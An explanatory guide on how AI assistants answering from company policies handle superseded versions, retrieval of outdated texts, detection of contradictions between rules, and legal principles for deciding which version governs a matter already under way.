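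Sometimes the search misses the new text because its wording differs from the question's. A memo might state only that "section 4 of FIN-07 ceases to apply on 1 June", without mentioning hotels. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes a software example. When someone asks whether a security flaw is still unpatched, the search finds the original warning, which matches the question almost word for word, but ranks the release note announcing the fix 420th among 2,300 documents.

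Bacellar proposes running a second search for anything that replaced the documents found in the first. On collections of security notices, overruled court decisions and drug records, ordinary search put the controlling document among its top five results and led to the right answer in 6% to 27% of cases. The two-stage search did both in 77% to 98% of cases. A company whose documents have a "supersedes" field can follow that link directly.

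### What an outdated passage does to the answer

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a capable model detects and ignores outdated passages. They used 317 *reversals*, cases in which official guidance changed on a known date: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for forty years had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

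The researchers first asked the model each question without any document, then added one genuine but outdated document and asked again. They counted an answer as *poisoned* only if the model was right the first time and wrong the second, which means retrieval caused the error.

When the outdated text had a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, it overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama-8B and 37% of those from Qwen-7B, both small open models. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge. These two comparisons used 53 and 51 questions.

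Outdated documents also misled larger models. Without a document, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, but when given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did better in other fields, changing 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but those samples are small.

The models' reliance on documents is useful when the documents are current. Six open models corrected between 97% and 100% of their earlier mistakes when given the up-to-date text under the same instruction. A company can't just tell its AI to rely less on documents, because the AI needs them for rules it never saw in training. The models in the experiment had the right answer and abandoned it, but a model asked about a private expense policy has no earlier answer to compare with version 3.

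Asking the model to judge a document's status first isn't a reliable fix. Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Of 53 questions it had answered correctly without help, it still got 35 wrong when a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated text.

### Dates and stated end dates

The most useful experiment for anyone designing a policy assistant varied only the date of the question. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a documented end date for the old guidance. For each reversal, they showed each model the old document twice, once with a question dated before the guidance ended and once with a question dated after. The correct response was the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

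| What the model was told | Qwen-72B switched | Llama-70B switched |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the document and date of the question | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating when the guidance stopped applying | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| The same, with the end of validity in a small table | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The poor result with dates alone is partly reasonable, because a document from 2015 may still be in force and its date doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. To switch correctly, the model would have to rely on its training for when the guidance changed. Once it had the end date, it only had to compare two dates, and the large models did that almost perfectly. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved much less, so a company that runs a small model on its own machines can't count on this method.

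Software should therefore put more than "2023" above a passage from version 3 when giving it to the model. It can add a line from the register, such as "In force from 2023 to 28 February 2026; replaced by FIN-07 version 4." It should also give the model the date the question concerns.

### Restricting the search to one version

VersionRAG, a system from Stuhlmann and colleagues, uses a language model to identify which document and version a question concerns, then searches only passages tagged with that document and version. The researchers compared it with plain retrieval on two sets of questions, using four language models.

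| Collection | Questions | Versions | Plain retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | 869 | 882 | 34.3–57.6% correct | 84.2–94.4% correct |
| Amended UK Acts | 547 | 355 | 20.7–26.0% correct | 67.6–74.8% correct |

The researchers wrote most of these questions to require knowledge of versions, so the figures don't predict how often a company's own assistant will be wrong. But they do show that organizing the index by version helps even without a record of changes, adding 21 to 47 percentage points on software. The plain filter on document and version fields came close to the system's graph and would give a company most of this gain, though the researchers tested it with only one language model.

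VersionRAG works with version numbers and can't convert a calendar date into a version. Employees rarely know version numbers and are more likely to ask about "my trip in May 2024", so the register's effective dates are needed to match the date to a version.

### Why changes have to be computed in advance

Filtering doesn't help with a question such as "When did the hotel cap go up to €180?" Version 3 gives a lower figure and version 4 gives €180, but neither records the change. Someone has to compare the two versions to find it, and a search that returns only a few passages may not include the relevant passage from each.

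Without a record of changes, the language model tends to guess. In the software tests, about 88% of its failures on such questions were confident wrong answers rather than replies of "I don't know." For example, when asked about a feature that arrived in version 3.13 of the programming language Python, the model answered 3.7.

VersionRAG compares versions when it builds the index. Ordinary software compares each version with the previous one line by line, a language model describes each difference in a sentence, and the system stores that sentence as a searchable record linked to both versions. For the expense policy, one record might read: "The hotel limit rose from €150 to €180 a night between versions 3 and 4." With the strongest of the four models, these records raised accuracy on changes that no document mentions from 59% to 86%.

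The records can only be as precise as the archive is complete. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept just 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version in which a change occurred in 19.6% of cases, but it still placed 85% of changes between the correct two surviving versions. If a company has lost version 2, its AI can still report that a rule changed between versions 1 and 3.

### Four ways to handle the old text

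A company can delete version 3, filter it out by date, rank it below newer texts, or show it to the model with the dates it was valid. The table shows what the model receives in each case when an employee asks about the general hotel limit.

| Choice | Question about today | Question about May 2024 | If version 3's end date is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old texts | Version 4 | No valid text | No effect |
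| Filter by date | Version 4 | Version 3 | Both versions appear in answers about today |
| Rerank by recency | Version 4 first | Version 4 first, wrongly | No effect, since ranking uses issue dates |
| Show both with validity dates | Both, labelled | Both, labelled | Version 3 looks current |

A company can retire a superseded policy by keeping it out of ordinary searches but available for questions about the past. Deleting it would be simpler, but the old text is still needed for late claims and audits. In Yadav's tests, a small model that had to give an answer repeated the old value 15% to 40% of the time with plain retrieval, and 0% to 3% of the time once software had retired the old statements.

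Yadav, who develops the product tested, used 20 to 30 pairs of short template sentences per test. The software retired a statement whenever a newer one gave a different value for the same thing, and it handled messier prose badly. That rule is also risky for policies, because the software could retire the Sales Travel Procedure's €220 in favor of version 4's €180, although nobody has revoked the procedure. Retirement should follow the register's "supersedes" field.

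**Filtering** gives the model only texts in force on the relevant date. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this for about 73,000 Chinese government documents, many with near-identical titles. The system scored 97.7 out of 100 on 200 questions, against 88.1 for a standard Google retrieval service. Wang, Jin and colleagues work for the vendor. The two systems also used different search methods and language models, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

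A filter can exclude the right document completely if its metadata is wrong. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters 1 March 2027 as version 4's start date. The filter then leaves no general policy in force for the salesperson's stay in March 2026, so the AI uses the only remaining hotel limit, from the Sales Travel Procedure, and pays €630 without detecting a conflict. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding a document only when the software assigns high confidence to its metadata, and otherwise just lowering its rank. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes one filter at a time in a fixed order, and it declines to answer if that fails too. Relaxing the date filter readmits old versions, so the AI should tell the employee when it has relaxed that filter.

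Documents without metadata need sorting first. *GVD* (Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) groups uploads into families of versions. Two documents belong together only if at least 75% of the rules in each have a close match in the other, which keeps a short memo from being grouped with a long manual. On 300 pairs of company documents, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches. It still sends changed values to a person for review.

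**Reranking** keeps every version but moves newer ones up. The formula that Ahmed and colleagues tested adds half of a passage's similarity score to half of a recency score, which runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. A passage with explicit wording about replacement gets another 0.1. Leaving that bonus aside, and using the invented similarity scores from earlier:

- Version 3: 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.41
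- Version 4: 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.905

If someone saves version 3 again in 2027 and the software reads the year from the file, version 3's score becomes 0.91 and version 4's falls to 0.405. Reranking in the experiment also depended on correct dates. With them, it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, though the old document still overturned more than half of the correct answers. Without dates, reranking made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

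Ranking by recency also favours texts that were never policy. In the expense case, draft version 5 and the finance manager's chat message may both be newer than version 4. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested retrieval on invented company policies and added recent chat rumours with wrong figures. Including time in the ranking still cut outdated answers about current rules from 35% to 6.7%. On questions about a past date, the time-aware ranking was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for plain retrieval, because it scored each text by its validity on that date. That gain required validity periods, which a rule that prefers the newest file doesn't use.

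**Showing both versions** suits questions about what changed, and cases where nobody has yet decided which date counts, but the model then has to choose correctly. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models current and outdated Wikipedia passages together, labelled each with the date of its last edit, and told the models to prefer the latest information. The outdated passages still cut the models' scores by at least 20%. The labels did not include the date a passage stopped being valid, so the result fits the 50-reversal test, where dates alone had only a weak effect. Large models in that test did far better with stated end dates, but they saw only one document at a time, so their near-perfect scores may not carry over to a prompt with several competing texts.

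The validity label should come from a database field, not from a sentence typed into the old document. Wang and colleagues point out that a replacement usually arrives after the old text has been indexed. With a field, the software can update one link instead of converting the passages again, and it can still write the label above each passage it sends to the model.

For most questions, a company can filter by date, keep old versions available for past dates and label every passage with its validity dates. The salesperson's claim is harder because version 4 took effect between her booking and her stay. Until the company decides whether the booking date or the stay date determines which version applies, the software should pass both versions to the model with their validity dates, instead of using the filter to choose between €450 and €540.

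## Search the documents for contradictions

Once the company has retired version 3 and set aside the draft and the chat message, two texts in the expense case still disagree. Version 4 sets a limit of €180, and the Sales Travel Procedure sets one of €220. Anyone who reads both will see the contradiction, but in a large collection someone first has to work out which two texts to compare.

A collection of *n* clauses contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The local government collection that As Sami and colleagues used has 1,755 clauses, or 1,539,135 pairs. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 4,275 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work. Doubling the number of clauses would roughly quadruple that time.

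Before any search, the software should use the register to select authoritative texts that were in force at the same time. Otherwise it will report every figure that changed between versions 3 and 4 of a policy as a contradiction.

### From requirements to policies

Software engineers worked on this problem early because long specifications can also contain incompatible requirements. In the 1990s, they could automatically check only requirements written in a rigid notation. Later, researchers trained classifiers for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Someone has to supply the two sentences, and the classifiers compare them without using the surrounding documents.

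Other researchers wrote rule-based tools for particular kinds of text. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran one of these tools, PolicyLint, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all in one company's policy and all false alarms. General-purpose language models identified many more contradictions with only a prompt.

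ALICE, a system from 2024, combines formal logic with a language model. It splits each requirement into a condition and an effect, then works through seven questions, such as whether two effects exclude each other and whether both conditions can hold at once. It answers them with the help of grammar rules and text comparisons, and uses GPT-3 for knowledge that those lack. On 1,071 pairs of requirements from an electric bus project, ALICE found 60% of the contradictions, and 94% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. GPT-3 alone found none but was still 97% accurate because almost all the pairs were consistent, so a vendor's accuracy figure is very weak evidence that a tool can detect contradictions.

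Newer models are good at detecting whether two passages contradict each other. *Detection of Contradictions and Inconsistencies in Regulatory Documents using Prompt-Engineering* reports that a prompt with 26 written rules achieved an F1 score of 0.851 on real company regulations, compared with 0.862 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. Choosing which passages to compare is harder. *Uncovering Inconsistencies and Contradictions in Financial Reports using Large Language Models* describes an earlier approach that uses embeddings to group related paragraphs.

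### How CLASH works

CLASH, the system that As Sami and colleagues built, narrows the search and then checks what remains:

1. **Add context.** Software splits the documents into sentences, and a language model writes a one-sentence explanation in front of each. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern leave, overtime or purchasing, so the added sentence specifies that it concerns vacation leave. The model works from a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side.
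2. **Retrieve neighbours.** Using embeddings of each clause together with its explanation, the software fetches the 50 most similar clauses.
3. **Write a contradiction.** A language model invents a clause that would contradict the original. The software moves clauses that resemble the invented one up the list and keeps the top 25.
4. **Screen permissively.** A small, cheap model examines the pairs in batches and keeps any that might conflict.
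5. **Verify in context.** A stronger model judges each remaining pair separately, with five clauses of surrounding text on either side of both clauses.

The invented clause helps because contradicting rules often use different words. Suppose a policy bars employees from scheduling leave in their final two weeks. The model writes the opposite, that they may schedule it. The software then scores every candidate clause *x* as follows:

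score(*x*) = 0.5 × similarity to the original + 0.5 × similarity to the invented clause

With invented numbers, a clause that lets departing staff use up their leave might score 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.78. A harmless clause about booking leave might score 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.75, even though it is closer to the original.

Keeping 25 neighbours for each of the 1,755 clauses gives 43,875 pairs. Removing duplicates leaves about 31,000, or 2% of all possible pairs, and the lightweight screen reduces these to 490.

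As Sami and colleagues sort contradictions into seven types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | One text | Another text |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Travellers must use the travel desk | Travellers must not use the travel desk |
| Numerical | Meals are paid up to €60 a day | Meals are paid up to €50 a day |
| Temporal | The new mileage rate starts on 1 March | The new mileage rate starts on 1 April |
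| Authority | The finance director has the final say on exceptions | The head of sales has the final say on exceptions |
| Process | Request cash advances only on the paper form | Request cash advances only in the app |
| Specificity | All staff fly economy, without exception | Sales staff fly business class on long flights |
| Permission/prohibition | Staff may add a holiday to a business trip | Staff may not add a holiday to a business trip |

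The types can overlap. The conflict between €180 and €220 in the expense case could count as numerical, or as a difference in specificity, because the Sales Travel Procedure covers only client visits.

### What the tests found

The researchers measured *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, and *recall*, the share of real conflicts that the system flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the result with the highest F1 for each collection.

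| Collection | Known conflicts | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government, 100 documents | 100, planted | GPT-5.1 | 0.938 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| University of South Florida, 43 documents | 50, planted | GPT-5.1 | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.869 |
| 52 non-disclosure agreements | 409, labelled by people | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.921 |

The third result comes from a system that compared contract clauses with 12 fixed statements, for example that the recipient may keep some confidential information. Finding conflicts between policies is a different task, because it requires comparing every clause with every other clause.

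Reading the surrounding text greatly reduced false alarms. When GPT-5.1 read only the two clauses in each pair from the local government documents, it confirmed 81 planted conflicts and raised 29 false alarms. When it also read the neighbouring clauses, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Policies often state a general rule in one sentence and its exception in the next, so a reader who sees only the rule finds a conflict that the exception resolves.

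The explanatory sentence in step 1 had less consistent effects. It raised the share of conflicts with a correct clause among the 20 nearest from 74% to 98% in the university collection, but only from 80% to 81% in the local government collection. Adding the invented contradictions then raised the local government share to 88%.

Conflicts across documents were harder to find. In the local government collection, the verifying models found 82% to 94% of contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two. Most of the pairs GPT-5.1 missed had reached the final step, where the model usually treated the clauses as covering different situations. It could likewise dismiss the conflict in the expense case by treating one text as covering travel in general and the other as covering sales.

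Simpler and more elaborate designs both did worse than a single reading with the neighbouring clauses. When the researchers gave a model one whole document at a time and asked for its contradictions, recall was above 90% but precision stayed below 14%, with seven or eight false alarms for every real conflict. Agents that could search for more evidence did no better than the single reading. On the local government documents, one such agent scored 0.690, against 0.840 for the single reading. The researchers suggest that the model used unrelated material in the extra text to explain conflicts away.

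### Five real contradictions

As Sami and colleagues also looked for conflicts that nobody had planted. Four language models voted on the candidates, and the researchers checked the shortlist against the original documents. They confirmed three contradictions in the University of South Florida's policies:

- One policy requires staff to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", and another requires the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form" for the same report.
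- One regulation allows the university to dismiss employees without permanent status at any time, with no right to file a grievance. Another lets such employees file a grievance if the university misapplies a regulation.
- A regulation makes any pay rise conditional on being in pay status, yet promises employees returning from unpaid leave the mandatory rises they missed.

The other two were in 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff:

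- One volume requires a rating of "Fully Successful" for a performance bonus. Another requires "Achieved Expectations", with every performance element met.
- One volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses in hiring. Another requires managers to select the spouse if she is among the best qualified.

Not all five are equally clear. The university could argue that an employee who has returned from leave is back in pay status when they receive the rise, so the two provisions fit together. Only the office responsible for the regulation can settle the question.

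Only two of the 30 candidates from the Defense Department search held up when checked, which also suggests that real documents need a lot of checking. Nobody knows how many real conflicts the system missed in either collection.

### Why planted conflicts can mislead

Researchers usually plant conflicts because they have few real ones to test on. Sami and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 46 studies of regulatory conflicts, in which 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic. In their own local government and university tests, they chose real clauses and wrote a contradicting clause for each, following a quota for the seven types. Volkenandt and Rumpe, in *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, generated variants of real automotive requirements because labelled industrial examples were scarce. Their 21,000 pairs are balanced across contradiction, agreement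 and neither, whereas most pairs in a real collection are unrelated.

Planting contradictions can also distort the scoring. In CLASH's tests, a planted clause sometimes matched a real clause other than its intended partner. CLASH treated these matches as side effects of planting and did not count them as false alarms, so its precision looks higher than it would if every pair other than the intended ones had counted.

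Results were weaker in a test on real police rules. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system on trial at a US police department. The test has 302 pairs of sections, 26 of which conflict, such as a two-hour and a four-hour requirement for the same annual training. Given both sections, the system recognized 23 of the 26 conflicts. When it had to find the matching section itself, it recognized 16, even though it checked every section of one document against every requirement in the other. The paper estimates that a version using similarity search to reduce computation would have caught about 42% of the conflicts.

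Similarity search can miss contradictions. For example, one rule forbids narcotics officers to wear a uniform off duty, and another requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither rule appeared among the other's 20 nearest passages.

Two of CLASH's techniques, adding context and inventing text to search with, did not improve the police system's results. One likely reason is that CLASH compares single sentences, while the police system indexes passages of about 600 tokens, which may each contain several unrelated rules. A company should therefore test such techniques on its own documents before paying for them.

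Ordinary software faults harmed the results as much as poor judgement did. In the first full run, 67 of the 127 related pairs never reached a language model, because the software overwrote parts of split PDFs with other parts, dropped short passages and cut off long batches. Anyone running a scan should first confirm that every clause is in the index.

False alarms will also make up a larger share of the flagged conflicts in daily use than in the test. With both sections supplied, the system flagged 57 conflicts, of which 23 were real, a precision of 40%. Baker and colleagues calculate that if real conflicts were ten times rarer, the system would flag about 2 of them along with the same 34 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 6%. These figures are approximate because the sample is small and models assigned most of the labels, with people checking only the disputed ones. Even when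 a scan reports no conflicts, it may have missed some.

### Checking rules with a logic solver

A logic solver takes rules written as formulas and works out whether any values satisfy all of them. Solvers of one kind, called SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), can also handle arithmetic, which makes them suitable for limits and deadlines. Let *r* be the nightly room rate on a client visit and *p* the amount the company pays:

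- Version 4: *p* = min(*r*, €180)
- Sales Travel Procedure: *p* = min(*r*, €220)

At *r* = €210, version 4 requires *p* to be €180 and the procedure requires it to be €210, so no value of *p* satisfies both. The solver can also prove that the texts conflict at every rate above €180 and at no lower rate. A language model can't guarantee this by reading a few examples.

The solver can miss a conflict if the formulas don't fully capture the rules. Suppose whoever translates the rules writes each limit as a simple ceiling, *p* ≤ €180 and *p* ≤ €220. A payment of €170 satisfies both, so the solver correctly reports that the formulas are consistent, and the finance office doesn't learn of the conflict.

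People can do the translation for a short text. *Towards Automating Inconsistency Checking of Legal Texts* (Libal and Tereza, 2020) demonstrated a machine-executable method on the circulation policy of a university library in Paris. For longer texts, *Translation Titans Reasoning Challenges* (2024) combines language models with an SMT solver to look for conflicting software requirements.

A model may translate consistently and still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) had a language model vote five times on each of 111 checks of whether one statement follows from another. The votes were unanimous in about 86% of the checks, but that measures only the model's consistency.

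One remedy is to turn the solver's finding into a question for a person. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a programming tool that encodes a specification in logic, runs a solver and presents each problem to the user as a choice between two options. For the expense case, the question could be: "On a client visit with a room at €210, does the company pay €180 or €210?" The finance director can answer that without reading a formula. The organization can then use a formal rule language to record which rule has priority.

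### Conflicts among three or more rules

Some conflicts don't show up in any pair. Suppose three approved texts contain these rules:

- Employees must file a claim within 10 days of returning.
- Every claim must include the card statement for the trip.
- The finance office issues the card statement 15 days after the employee returns.

Any two of these three rules are compatible, but no employee can file a valid claim under all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets can also conflict even when every pair is compatible, so checking every pair can't show that a collection is consistent. Checking every group of three isn't practical, because 1,755 clauses form about 899 million such groups.

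The QXR method first asks a language model whether all the claims can be true together. If not, it splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If each half is consistent alone, the conflict must span both, so QXR keeps one half intact while narrowing down the other, then narrows down the first. It ends with an inconsistent group that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. In theory, if the model never errs, the number of questions needed to find a conflict of *k* claims among *N* grows with *k* log *N*, while checking every pair takes a number that grows with *N*².

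QXR then deletes as few claims as it can to remove the conflicts. In one test on sets of about 30 factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked to clean up the whole set at once, and 97% with QXR. In another test, it kept 98% without QXR and 96% with it. The large gain in the first test shows that QXR preserves valid claims, but it doesn't show that QXR finds three-way conflicts, because every conflict in that test was between two claims.

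A company could search all the clauses on one subject at a time, such as travel claims. It shouldn't let the software choose what to delete, because the smallest deletion might remove the rule with the highest authority, and He and colleagues warn that a consistent set need not be true.

### A review routine

The best time to scan a policy is before anyone approves it. Draft version 5, with its €200 limit, would also conflict with the Sales Travel Procedure, and the finance director could resolve the conflict before signing. Comparing 40 changed clauses with a collection of 1,755 takes about 70,000 comparisons, under 5% of a full search. In the police trial, checking one procedure against two others cost $1.60 and took two and a half minutes. A similarity-based scan of the whole library cost about $13.

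A full scan is still worth running on a schedule, perhaps every quarter, and after any change of model or prompt. A newer model can do worse at this task. When Baker and colleagues switched the model that confirmed conflicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, recall fell from 88% to 42%, although the prompts had been written for the older model. A company can keep a set of confirmed conflicts and test every new configuration on it.

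The number of conflicts in each report is a poor measure of progress. Editing documents changes which passages are most similar to one another, so a similarity-based scan may stop reporting a conflict that nobody has fixed. To confirm that a conflict is fixed, the policy office should compare the two documents directly.

The owners of both documents should confirm each conflict, and if they disagree, someone with authority over both should decide. The difference may be intentional. The Bank for International Settlements used a language model to compare the terms of bank securities with capital rules, then left experts to assess whether each of the 79 recurring differences was permitted, material or actionable. Similarly, the head of sales may have a written approval for the €220 limit that was never entered in the register.

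For the expense case, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | FIN-07 version 4 and SAL-12 version 1, with the exact wording of both hotel clauses |
| Situation | Client visit with a room above €180 a night |
| Consequence | Under version 4, €540 for this claim; under the procedure, €630 |
| Scan | Date, model and prompt version |
| Confirmed by | Finance director and head of sales, with the date |
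| Ruling | None yet |
| Until then | Refer affected claims to the finance office |

The office should also keep the pairs it rejects, with its reasons, so later scans can skip them until someone edits either clause. When an employee asks about hotel limits for a client visit, the software should retrieve this record along with the two clauses, so the AI doesn't present either €180 or €220 as settled.

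## Choose the version for matters already under way

Version 3 was current when the salesperson booked and version 4 was current when she stayed, so telling the AI to "use the current version" doesn't settle her claim. The company first has to choose which event's date determines the version that applies. The figures below exclude the Sales Travel Procedure, which raises a separate question.

### Five possible reference dates

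| Reference date | Result for this claim | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Version 3, €450 | Employees can check the limit before they commit any money | Old limits survive for months on trips booked early |
| Event (each hotel night) | Version 4, €540 | Everyone who travels on the same night has the same limit | The limit can fall after an employee has booked |
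| Application (filing the claim) | Version 4, €540 | The software records the date automatically | Employees can pick the better limit by filing early or late |
| Decision | Version 4, €540 | Reviewers need only one version, and a correction reaches the whole backlog at once | A slow reviewer can change the result |
| Payment | Version 4, €540 | Each month's payments follow one set of rules | A delayed bank run can change an amount that someone has already approved |

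Four of the five dates lead to version 4, but this is weak support for it because three of them depend only on when somebody did the paperwork. The reason for the change matters more than this count. If version 3 had wrongly refused to pay for wheelchair-accessible rooms, the company would want the correction to apply to every pending claim, so it might choose the decision date for that clause. For an ordinary price limit, it matters more that employees can plan and that colleagues on the same trip are treated alike.

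### The presumption against retroactive rules

Courts face this problem whenever a statute changes during a lawsuit. *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994, involved a worker who quit her job at a Texas plastic-bag plant in January 1986 after a coworker harassed her. Federal law then gave her no right to damages. Congress created one in November 1991, while her appeal was pending, and she asked the courts to apply it to her case.

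The Court set out a test with two steps:

1. Has Congress expressly stated which cases the new law covers? If so, courts follow that.
2. If not, would the new law impair rights that someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions? If so, courts presume that it doesn't apply to those earlier events.

The worker lost. The 1991 Act was to "take effect upon enactment", which set a start date but did not specify which events the Act covered. Version 4's "effective 1 March 2026" has the same gap.

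The Court's main reason was that people should be able to know the rules when they act. It accepted that retroactive rules can serve good purposes, such as correcting a mistake, but it wanted Congress to choose them openly. Applying the Act to older cases would serve its purpose more fully, but the Court did not consider that enough, because a legislator might support a new right only for the future.

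Applying a new rule to a case that began earlier doesn't by itself make the rule retroactive. A judge deciding whether to order someone to stop doing something can use current law, since the order affects only future conduct. The Court also looked at each provision separately. A new right to a jury trial would ordinarily apply to any later trial, whereas new punitive damages for old conduct would raise a serious constitutional question. A company can likewise give different clauses of one policy different reference dates.

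### Procedure and substance

The jury-trial example reflects a common distinction between substantive and procedural rules. Substantive rules determine people's rights and duties, and normally apply only to events after they take effect. Procedural rules govern how someone pursues or decides a claim, and often apply at once. Portolano's *The European Court of Justice rules on temporal applicability of EU law* describes this distinction as established EU case law.

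Latvia's supreme court used the distinction in a competition case in December 2025, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). One new rule lets judges estimate a loss from the evidence on file if the exact figure is practically impossible to determine. The court classed this rule as procedural and applied it to older offences, provided the lawsuit began after the rule came into force. It held that another provision did not apply to offences committed before that provision took effect.

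A new claim form is a procedural change. Finance can require it for every claim filed from 1 March, including claims for January trips, because switching forms takes employees only a few minutes. Changes to deadlines need more care. Suppose an employee returns from a trip on 10 February with 90 days to file, and the company cuts the period to 30 days from 15 March. Under the new rule, her time would have run out on 12 March, three days before the rule began, so if the company applied it to her, she would lose money she was already owed.

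Bion, in *Court of Justice points out that EU law applied to United Kingdom*, reports that the EU's burden-of-proof rules for discrimination cases still govern an employment dispute that arose before the Brexit transition period ended in 2020, even if the court rules later. These rules, which determine who has to prove what, also sound procedural. Asking what the person would lose from a change is therefore safer than relying on whether the change is called procedural.

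### Accrued rights and future effects

When a legislature repeals a law, people may still have debts, claims or penalties under it. *Savings provisions* keep the old law in force for those purposes. Under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2024; 1 U.S.C. 109), a repeal doesn't cancel a penalty or liability incurred under the old statute unless the repealing Act expressly provides for it. Section 16 of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978* also protects any right "acquired, accrued or incurred" under the old law, unless the repealing Act shows a contrary intention. An accrued right is one a person has already earned.

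An employee who stayed in a hotel in January and files her claim in April therefore has a good argument that the company still owes her up to €150 a night under version 3. Section 16 also prevents a repeal from reviving an older law. By the same logic, if the finance director withdrew version 4, version 3 wouldn't automatically come back into force.

Some situations begin under one rule and continue under the next. In EU law, a new rule does not apply to matters that became final under the old one, but it does apply to "their future effects" (*Commission v Moravia Gas Storage*, 2015). The court had relied on the same principle in *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a case about a language assistant's existing employment contract. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from China. The country's Civil Code took effect in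 2021, and it applies to disputes over performance after that date even if the contract was made earlier.

When the rate of annual leave changes, employees keep the leave they have already accrued, and the new rate applies only to later months. Suppose employees earn 2.5 days a month until the end of June and 2 days a month from July. Someone who works the whole year earns 6 × 2.5 + 6 × 2 = 27 days. Applying the new rate to the whole year would give her 24 days and take away three she had already earned.

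### Milder penalties

Punishment often follows a different rule, *lex mitior*. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) explains that under this rule a more lenient criminal law applies to acts committed before its enactment. This isn't the default everywhere. The *Landgraf* opinion notes that repealing a penalty barred punishment for earlier acts at common law, but 1 U.S.C. 109 reversed that rule for federal statutes.

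An employer can adopt the milder-penalty rule for its own discipline. Suppose an employee charges a private dinner to the company card in January, when the penalty is a written warning. On 1 March the company reduces the penalty to a verbal reminder, and her hearing is on 10 March. Under the rule, her manager should give her the reminder. The company can still ask her to repay the cost of the dinner, since repayment isn't a punishment. If the company had made the penalty harsher, she would still get the written warning.

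### Employee handbooks and student catalogues

Employers can usually change their policies more freely than legislatures can change laws, but an old policy may have become part of an employee's contract. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a California Supreme Court case, concerned a telephone company's 1986 promise to retrain and reassign managers whose jobs it eliminated. The promise was to last as long as no change materially affected the company's business plan. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992. It chose not to argue in court that any such change had occurred.

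The court ruled 4–3 for the company. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't interfere with vested benefits, such as pension rights employees have already secured. The promise of job security wasn't a vested benefit. The dissenting judges objected that an employer could use such a promise to keep employees in good times, then drop it in a downturn, when employees needed it.

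Arizona's Supreme Court had reached a different result in 1999. ITT's handbook promised to lay off junior employees first. In 1989 the company added a clause reserving the right to "amend, modify or cancel this handbook" (*Demasse v. ITT Corporation*, Justia). Four years later it began choosing whom to lay off by ability and performance, and ten days into the new policy it laid off the employees who later sued.

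The trial judge had ruled that only the most recent handbook counted, according to vLex's *Demasse v. ITT Corp*. That rule is easy to administer. Another opinion in the dispute, also on vLex, warned of "chaos" if employees hired at different times worked under different handbooks. Arizona's Supreme Court accepted that inconvenience and held that once a promise is part of an employee's contract, the employer needs the employee's agreement to change it. An employee doesn't agree just by continuing to work, the court held.

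When an AI answers a personnel question, the right version may therefore depend on where the employee works, when the company hired her and what she has signed since. Two colleagues who ask about layoffs on the same day could need different answers.

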